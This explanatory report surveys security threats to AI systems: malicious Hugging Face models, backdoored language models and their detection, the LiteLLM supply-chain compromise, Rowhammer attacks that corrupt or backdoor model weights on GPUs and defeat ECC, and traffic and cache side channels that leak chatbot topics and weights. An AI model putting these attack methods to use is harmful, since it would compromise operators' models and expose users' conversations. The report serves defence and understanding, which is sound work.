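In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that performed hidden actions when someone loaded them. Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious". One gave a remote machine full control of the user's device. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on the site.

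A scanner can look for this code by reading a pickle file's instructions without running them. It raises an alarm if an instruction would call a function that runs system commands. This catches crude attacks, but an attacker can look for a dangerous function missing from the scanner's list. Hugging Face had not detected any of the models that JFrog flagged in 2024. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security warn against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety.

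The safetensors format, developed by Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file can't run an attacker's code unless the loader has a bug. This protection doesn't depend on detecting malicious files. Each file starts with the length of its header, followed by a text header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The weights follow as raw numbers, which the loader only has to copy into memory.

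Neither defence stops Paxton-Fear's kind of attack. If the spammer who changed the filter's weight for "winner" to −2 saved the filter in safetensors, the file would still be valid, because −2 is as acceptable a weight as +2. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls would miss the change because it adds none. Similarly, a backdoored coding model does no harm when it loads. It does harm only later, when somebody runs the flawed code it writes.

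To detect a backdoor, a scanner would have to work out the model's behaviour from its weights. Microsoft released research towards such a scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but as with other backdoor detectors, a clean result would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Safetensors protects only the weight file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the user has to run to load them, and malicious code there is as dangerous as it is in a pickle file.

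### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers have already compromised the software around models on a large scale. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single way to use models from many providers. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without pinning it to an exact version, so it picked up a compromised copy.

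According to LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, this did so much damage because every step of the build ran in one shared environment that also held long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. They believe the compromised scanner could read these credentials and that the attackers then used them. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages, also attributes the attack to a credential exposed through Trivy.

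At 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they added 1.82.8. They didn't change the main source code on GitHub, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed together, the malware also tried to install a backdoor on every computer in the cluster.

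Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. The file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until a machine at the company FutureSearch crashed, which exposed the attack. A code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM had installed it automatically on that machine. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls the runaway loop a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

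Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The longer time is more plausible, because if the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, they would have been gone half an hour before FutureSearch discovered the attack. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check their systems.

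One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach may also have exposed datasets used by Mercor's customers. FutureSearch does not describe the malware as altering models, but stolen cloud credentials could give an attacker access to the storage where a company keeps its weights or training data.

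People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Pinning works best with a hash, another name for the checksum described earlier. A publisher runs a file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The user runs the downloaded file through the same function and compares the two codes. Changing even one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Help Net Security reports that researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters, in an attack called BadEngram. Comparing hashes would reveal this change as reliably as a change to every parameter.

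But the user needs a hash recorded before the attack or one from a source the attacker doesn't control. If a registry computes a hash from each upload, a malicious upload will also have a matching hash. Checking the new version of LiteLLM against the registry's own hash on 24 March would therefore not have revealed the attack. Users who had pinned version 1.82.6 by its hash were safe that day.

A digital signature connects a file's hash to its publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key with everyone. It signs the hash with the private key, and users check the signature with the public one. An attacker who breaks into the download site can replace both the file and its hash, but can't sign the replacement without the private key. After the attack, LiteLLM began to sign its Docker images. Dholakia and Jaff want users to recognise a false release even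 if someone publishes it with stolen credentials.

Signing a model takes more work because a model is usually several files. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that a model may need a vocabulary, configuration files and code as well as weights, and that tampering with any of them can change what the model does. A publisher can hash every file, list the hashes in one document and sign that document. The Exchange describes work by the Open Source Security Foundation on a common specification for signing models.

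A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For software, it names each package and its version. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with complete lists could search them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and find copies that other packages had installed, as happened at FutureSearch. A bill of materials for an AI system also lists its models and datasets, ideally with their hashes. It might record that a model started as Qwen2.5 and was fine-tuned on a particular dataset. If that dataset later turns out to be poisoned, users can find every model that lists it. But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out, and a dataset's name doesn't show that ten of its examples are malicious.

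The table shows when checking a model's hash and signature would reveal an attack.

| What the attacker does | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Alters the developer's file on the download site | Yes |
| Publishes an altered copy under another name | Only if the user insists on the original developer's signature |
| Takes over the developer's signing process | No |
| Poisons the data before the developer trains the model | No |

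Attackers have already taken over the release process for ordinary software. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through 32 packages in a Red Hat collection on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers hijacked the automated publishing system's credentials, so the malicious packages carried integrity signatures.

People disagree about how much the second row of the table matters. In a reply to Semgrep, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it can't affect anyone who has pinned the original. That is correct, but the original's hash doesn't help the many people who deliberately download modified copies, such as a compressed version that runs on a smaller computer. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a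 model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

Semgrep and flyingpenguin also draw different lessons from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it compiled. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading those programs' source code. Semgrep uses this example to show why users have to trust everything that went into building a model. flyingpenguin replies that programmers can expose such a compiler by rebuilding it independently and comparing the results. The equivalent for a model, it says, is to retrain it from verified data, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes both data and weights.

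Even if a developer can afford retraining, it rarely gives exactly the same weights, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. Retraining would also expose only tampering that happened after the developer recorded the data. If the ten poisoned examples were already in the dataset, retraining faithfully on it would probably reproduce the backdoor.

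## Runtime attack by bit flips in GPU memory

A company can check a model's hash and signature and still end up running different weights, because the checks cover the file, while the model runs from a copy in memory. That memory is usually on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculations. Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory without having permission to write to it. The attacker's program reads its own data over and over, and the resulting electrical disturbance alters nearby data that belongs to someone else.

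Researchers have known about Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Between July 2025 and August 2026, a group at the University of Toronto published three increasingly powerful versions for Nvidia GPUs. These are laboratory results. According to Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, there are no reports of anyone using Rowhammer in a real attack.

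### How repeated reading flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. Opening a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Some cells use a charge to represent 1 and others to represent 0, so bits can flip in either direction.

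Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured this on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. It refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row in that time. The memory has a built-in defence that looks for rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows at once. The team overwhelmed it by rotating among 24 rows. Their program could open about 393,000 rows per refresh period, so each of the 24 rows got

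393,000 / 24 ≈ 16,400 openings

This is not far above the minimum of 12,300, which helps explain why flips were rare. The team tested four banks, the sections into which a memory chip divides its rows, for about 30 hours each and found only eight flips.

### Why one bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, five give the exponent E, and ten give a fraction m between 0 and 1. The weight is normally

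w = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m)

For a weight of 0.5, s and m are 0 and E is 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, E becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

Most weights in a typical neural network are between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it usually makes the weight 65,536 times as large. The small spam filter would block every email containing a word with a weight of 32,768, regardless of the other words. In a neural network, the huge number passes into later layers and outweighs the rest of the calculation.

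For the GPUHammer attack, Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud customers do. The attacker can run ordinary programs without special privileges. A typical turn lasts 250 milliseconds, or about 11 refresh periods. The attacker first looks for weak cells in its own share of the memory, then releases a piece that contains one. The victim's software then stores part of its model in that piece.

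The team tried this on five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each model and each flip tested, they made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent, while random guessing would give about 0.1 per cent. With one of the flips, the models had lost over 99 per cent of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

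The damage depended on the bit's position. Two of the four flips tested hit the top exponent bit and ruined every model, while the other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. None of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format were not seriously damaged. The attacker also couldn't choose which weight to hit. The attack can sabotage a model, but it doesn't let the attacker control the model's answers.

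### Taking over the whole GPU

A GPU keeps a page table for each program, which records where in physical memory the program's data is. The page tables are also in GPU memory, so Rowhammer can change them too. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this to take control of all the memory on an A6000. The attack became public in April 2026.

A flipped bit in a page table sends the attacker's program to the wrong place in memory. The team arranged the memory so that this place held another of the program's page tables. By editing that table, the program could then read or write any address on the card without flipping any more bits.

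The team used this access to copy the weights of a running language model and to steal cryptographic keys, which worked in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also attacked cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that many AI programs use for matrix multiplication. They wanted to damage every model that used the library by changing a single branch instruction, which can make a program jump to a different part of its code.

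The library had 5,436 candidate branches. The team changed branches at random for 24 hours without finding one that damaged all the models. They then found a suitable branch in under two hours by disabling large blocks of code, checking which ones affected accuracy, and narrowing the search from there. Removing that branch cut the accuracy of the same five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and changed their running time by less than 7 per cent. The attack changed ordinary code and left the weights unchanged.

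Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthier than changing weights because users can't inspect the library's code once it is on the GPU. That makes the cause hard to find, but users would almost certainly notice a classifier that is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

The attack could also spread from the GPU to the rest of the computer. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the main processor and manages the GPU, accepted some messages from the card without checking them. By forging these messages, the team gained root access, or full administrator control of the machine. This worked even when the IOMMU, a component that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was turned on.

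### Overcoming error correction

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both required the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended turning ECC on and warned that the risk depended on the memory, platform, design and settings, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. But ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. The GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud companies left ECC off by default on cards of this kind.

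ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, each block of 16 bytes appears to have one byte of check bits. The code allows only certain combinations of data and check bits, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid combination, so the memory controller can restore it. After two flips, the controller can detect the error but can't determine the original combination. Three flips can leave the block only one flip away from a different valid combination. The controller then flips a fourth bit, which produces the wrong data, and reports a successful repair.

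Earlier GPU attacks produced too few flips for two or three to land in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more. GPUHammer opened all its rows equally often, including decoys that served only to distract the memory's defence. GPUThor opened the important rows much more often than the decoys, up to about 110,000 times per refresh period. The table compares the two methods on four banks of each card, with ECC off.

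| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

The team then turned on ECC on the A6000 and attacked four banks again. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected without reporting an error. Each of the 94 errors stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues estimate that, at about one error per hour, an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for around 5.5 hours a day.

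They also obtained root access with ECC on. The triple flip let them alter a page table much as in GPUBreach, and this attack worked with the IOMMU on. The double flips were harder to use because the GPU shuts down its programs after detecting one. But the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted page table in the meantime. This second attack required the IOMMU to be off, and 26 of the 94 errors were suitable for it.

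With both protections on, the attack therefore depended on a single triple flip. That isn't very reassuring, because the four banks make up only about 1 per cent of the card's memory, and more triple flips may be possible in the rest.

The A6000 was the only card on which the team tested GPUThor with ECC on. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider didn't let the team turn on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly describes the attack as gaining root access on all four types of card with ECC on. The Next Web also reported that the exploit code would become public on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier to copy.

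ECC still makes the attacker's work much harder. GPUThor needed about a minute from start to finish on each of the four cards with ECC off. With ECC on, finding usable flips on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. During those four days, an administrator could notice a rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

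Nvidia's updated advice from August 2026 recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

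### Cards with no flips

GPUHammer found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, HBM2e. GPUThor tested more cards with a stronger method and also found none on the laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30 or several workstation cards from the newer Ada generation.

These cards may still be vulnerable, because the team tested only 1 gigabyte of memory on each one and thinks some may have a different built-in defence that needs a different attack pattern. Memory type alone doesn't explain the difference between cards, because the A10 uses GDDR6, as the four vulnerable cards do. Sims reports that another group, from the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech, also found the RTX 3060, a gaming card, to be vulnerable.

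None of the three Toronto papers reports flips on the H100 or newer data-centre cards, which companies use for many of their largest models. The memory in these cards has built-in error correction, which would hide single flips. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, as GPUThor showed with ECC.

### Backdoors from a few flips

Sabotage is easy to notice, so other researchers have used Rowhammer to add a backdoor, which leaves a model working normally until its trigger appears. A network multiplies each weight by a number that depends on the input. If that number is close to zero for ordinary pictures, an attacker can make the weight much larger with little effect on the model's answers for those pictures. The attacker then computes the trigger, a pattern of small changes that makes the number large. Adding this pattern to any picture pushes the model towards the attacker's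 chosen answer.

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one early method needed 84 bit flips for a small image classifier and a later one needed 12. OneFlip, which Xiang Li and colleagues presented in 2025, needs only one flip in a model with 32-bit weights.

But a single flip is useful only if the attacker can produce it. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable, and the locations of these cells differ even between chips of the same model. Hammering a row may also flip other bits, which can spoil the backdoor or reduce the AI model's normal accuracy.

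ROBBIN therefore starts from a map of the weak cells in the victim's memory chip. It tries different placements of the model's weights in that memory, simulates all the flips that hammering would cause, and keeps the placements that make the backdoor work best without hurting normal accuracy too much. On three memory chips, the attacked models put close to 90 per cent of pictures with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category (the attack success rate). Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83 per cent. The models were small classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the chips were ordinary computer memory rather than GPU memory.

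In *BridgeHammer*, the same group later extended the method to a model running on a GPU (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026). They used an Intel Core i7-8700, an older processor with a small built-in GPU that shares the computer's main memory. The attacker's program ran on the main processor and changed weights that the GPU then used. Across three image classifiers, each in an 8-bit and a 32-bit version, the attack success rate averaged 88.9 per cent and accuracy on ordinary pictures 86.3 per cent.

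BridgeHammer requires a lot of access to the victim's computer. The attacker has to run a program on it, know which model it uses and map the weak cells in its memory. The attacker must also pause the victim's program twice, once to move the weights onto weak cells and once to flip the bits. Linux normally lets one program pause another only if both run under the same user account or the first has administrator rights. An attacker with that much access could often find an easier way to tamper with the model.

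Nobody has yet shown this kind of backdoor in a large language model on a data-centre GPU. An attacker with the access that GPUBreach provides wouldn't need to find the right weak cells, because they could write any weights directly into memory. In their attacks on models, Lin and colleagues used that access only to destroy accuracy and copy weights.

### Checking the weights in memory

An operator can detect changed weights by hashing the copy in memory and comparing the result with a hash of the original weights. BridgeHammer flips bits after the software has loaded the weights and before the model answers its first question, so a single check during loading would miss the change. The operator has to repeat the check while the model is running. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, and reading all of it for each check uses memory bandwidth that the model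 needs. Checking less often uses less bandwidth but leaves a changed model in service for longer. Once a check fails, the operator can remove the change by reloading the weights from a clean copy.

*GPUBreach* says that integrity checks can easily detect changed weights, and *GPUHammer* mentions checksums as a possible defence, but neither paper tests such a check against its attack. A check on the weights would miss the altered cuBLAS branch. An attacker who controls all of the GPU's memory might also be able to tamper with a check that runs on the same GPU.

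Operators can also regularly test the model on questions with known answers. These tests would quickly reveal the collapse in accuracy caused by either GPUHammer or the altered library. As with poisoned models, they wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

### Not sharing GPUs

GPUHammer's attack on another customer's model works only if the attacker and the victim have data in the same memory bank. An operator can prevent this by giving each customer a separate GPU, but cards will then sit idle whenever their users have nothing to run. Lin and colleagues say that Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature also blocks the attack, because it divides a card's memory so that customers don't share banks. Only some cards have this feature.

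Having its own GPU doesn't protect a company from programs it runs itself. GPUBreach and GPUThor can take over a machine used by only one customer, starting from any program allowed to use the GPU. That program could come from a careless employee or a malicious software package, so the company also has to control what runs on the GPU.

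## Runtime leaks of conversations and model weights

An attacker who reaches a running system can also steal information without changing the model. GPUBreach, for example, copied the weights of a language model out of a GPU's memory. Spying on conversations can take much less access. Someone who can only watch the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot may be able to work out what they are discussing.

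### What encrypted traffic reveals

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, hides the text of each message but not its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek's web chatbot sent 102 bytes of fixed data with each token, so a 107-byte packet contained a five-character token.

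Packet timing can also reveal how predictable the text is. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the model checks them together. When the draft is right, several tokens arrive at once, so predictable text comes in bigger bursts.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. The lengths of individual tokens are harder to see when a service sends several tokens together.

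### Picking out one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic without reconstructing any text. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

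The researchers recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted piece of the answers. For each model, they then trained classifiers to separate answers about money laundering from the rest. They held back 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on new wordings.

Recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. The study's main score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. The best classifier scored above 98 per cent for 12 of the 28 models, according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives the number as 17.

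A real eavesdropper would look for a rare topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision at a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to one about money laundering. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tokens per packet | Main score | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
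| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, the estimated precision was 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall. An eavesdropper would miss four in five of these conversations but raise no false alarms. However, the experiment was too small to establish this. If each test used a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm would correspond to 4.27 per 10,000 conversations. Precision at 50 per cent recall would then be

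0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 per cent

Four of the models have exactly this figure, so the difference between 100 and 10.5 per cent probably came from a single misjudged question. McDonald and Bar Or call the estimates extrapolations and advise caution. But they found that more training data made the attack stronger, and they didn't test longer conversations, which may reveal more.

The classifier only detects whether a conversation is about a topic that the eavesdropper chose and collected examples of in advance. The attack doesn't decrypt anything or recover the user's words, but it could still be dangerous for someone asking about a protest or banned book. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the study, the eavesdropper could be a government with access to an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

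### Padding, batching and decoys

After McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed message, which disguises the token's length. In a test on Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced the attack's main score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent.

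Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk, though the improvement may seem small. The main experiment gives some support for this view, since a score of 93.4 per cent there went with an estimated precision of only 1.5 per cent at 20 per cent recall. An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic would therefore get mostly false alarms. But padding doesn't hide timing, and a better classifier could make the attack practical again.

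McDonald and Bar Or also simulated two other defences. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but the attack's score against GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, for reasons they couldn't explain. Adding decoy packets at random intervals reduced the score against the same model from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would give strong protection, but it uses more bandwidth and slows the answer down.

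A provider's padding may also disappear before the answer reaches the user. Many companies build chatbots on another provider's model. Their servers receive the padded messages, remove the padding and send the tokens on to the user. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, where large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run their own chatbots. On a chatbot built on a GPT model, their classifier chose the correct medical topic from ten options 92 per cent of the time.

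The researchers then tried to recover whole conversations. The attacker first asks the same chatbot many questions and records the traffic. When a victim's conversation produces similar traffic, a language model uses the recorded examples to guess the text, and the attacker checks each guess by sending it to the chatbot and comparing the traffic. On medical and legal questions, this recovered about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. But many of the questions followed a predictable form, such as asking which disease on a list fits some symptoms. A reconstruction also counted as successful if its meaning was at least 50 per cent similar to the original, so the eavesdropper learns only the gist of the conversation.

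Encrypted traffic can also reveal what agents are working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis. Using only one agent's encrypted traffic, a classifier identified the team's task with 66.5 or 78 per cent accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. In a separate test on ten chat models, removing either the packet-size or the timing features hardly affected the classifier's ability to identify the model. This suggests that hiding only one of them isn't enough, though the researchers didn't test a real padding scheme. They also ran all the models on their own server, where traffic is less noisy than on the internet.

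Caches can also leak conversations. A service may store its calculations for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the second answer begin sooner. An attacker who shares the cache can therefore send guesses and time the replies to learn what someone else has asked. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying every token of the answer by the same amount, which preserves the normal gaps between tokens. Delaying only the first token doesn't stop the leak, because the model keeps generating in the meantime and the next tokens come out in a burst.

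### Routes to the weights

Stealing weights takes more access than watching traffic, but the reward is much greater. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would avoid the training cost and could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

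RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and found real-world examples of the vast majority, mostly from attacks on other kinds of target. Many are ordinary computer break-ins that use a stolen password, an unpatched program or a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. Others rely on people, such as a bribed employee or an accomplice who gets hired. A thief can also enter the building, and a $180 USB cable can give full remote control of a computer. The list also includes copying a model through its answers.

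Strong protection against one of these routes doesn't make up for weak protection against another. RAND therefore describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
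| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether developers must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

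In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND concluded that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models. The facilities would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Because they would have limited connectivity and fixed software, RAND recommends them for pilot projects, national security and emergency response rather than for general use.

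Developers say little about their own defences. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that this wasn't public information. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

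Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. These measures target criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The policy does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to the text quoted in the critical essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

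### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and its servers can send out no more than one megabyte per second in total. Copying the weights would take

10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 100 megabytes per second, the theft would take less than three hours. The lower limit gives the security team much more time to notice it and cut the connection. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary in 2025.

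Text takes up little space by comparison. At about 4.5 characters per token, one megabyte per second is enough for about 220,000 tokens per second, not counting the extra data sent with each message. A service that also produces video would need a higher limit, as would engineers who move weights between data centres. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and harm it.

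A thief can try to get around the limit by compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4, which would cut the copying time to 2.9 days but might make the copied model perform somewhat worse. If each server has its own limit, the thief can use several servers at once. An intruder with administrator rights might turn off a limit set in software, and for SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware. Even a hardware limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, and an 11-day delay helps only if someone is watching the traffic.

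### Confidential computing

A company can encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them to run the model. While they are decrypted, an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to read them. Confidential computing uses a processor with a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read.

Before sending weights to such a machine, the owner needs to know what software will handle them. The processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The owner's key server releases the key for decrypting the weights only if both the signature and the hash are correct.

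RAND reports that its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. The technology can also hide users' prompts from the company running the server.

However, encrypting memory doesn't necessarily hide which parts of it a program uses. An attack called TDXRay exploits this kind of side channel to reconstruct prompts, according to *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence. The leak comes from the tokeniser, which splits a prompt into tokens. It looks up pieces of text in a table, so the pattern of lookups depends on what the user wrote. *OTRO* hides this pattern but makes the tokeniser about 19 times slower. Tokenising normally takes about 7 per cent of the wait for the first token, so the whole service slows down much less. TDXRay recovers prompts, not weights, but it shows that a program inside the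 protected area can still leak the data it is processing.

### Known leaks and break-ins

No AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights from its servers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in 2024.

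The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

Two security companies showed in 2026 that outsiders could get into other parts of leading laboratories. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started with a malicious image on a public developer forum and spent less than $3,000 on AI services.

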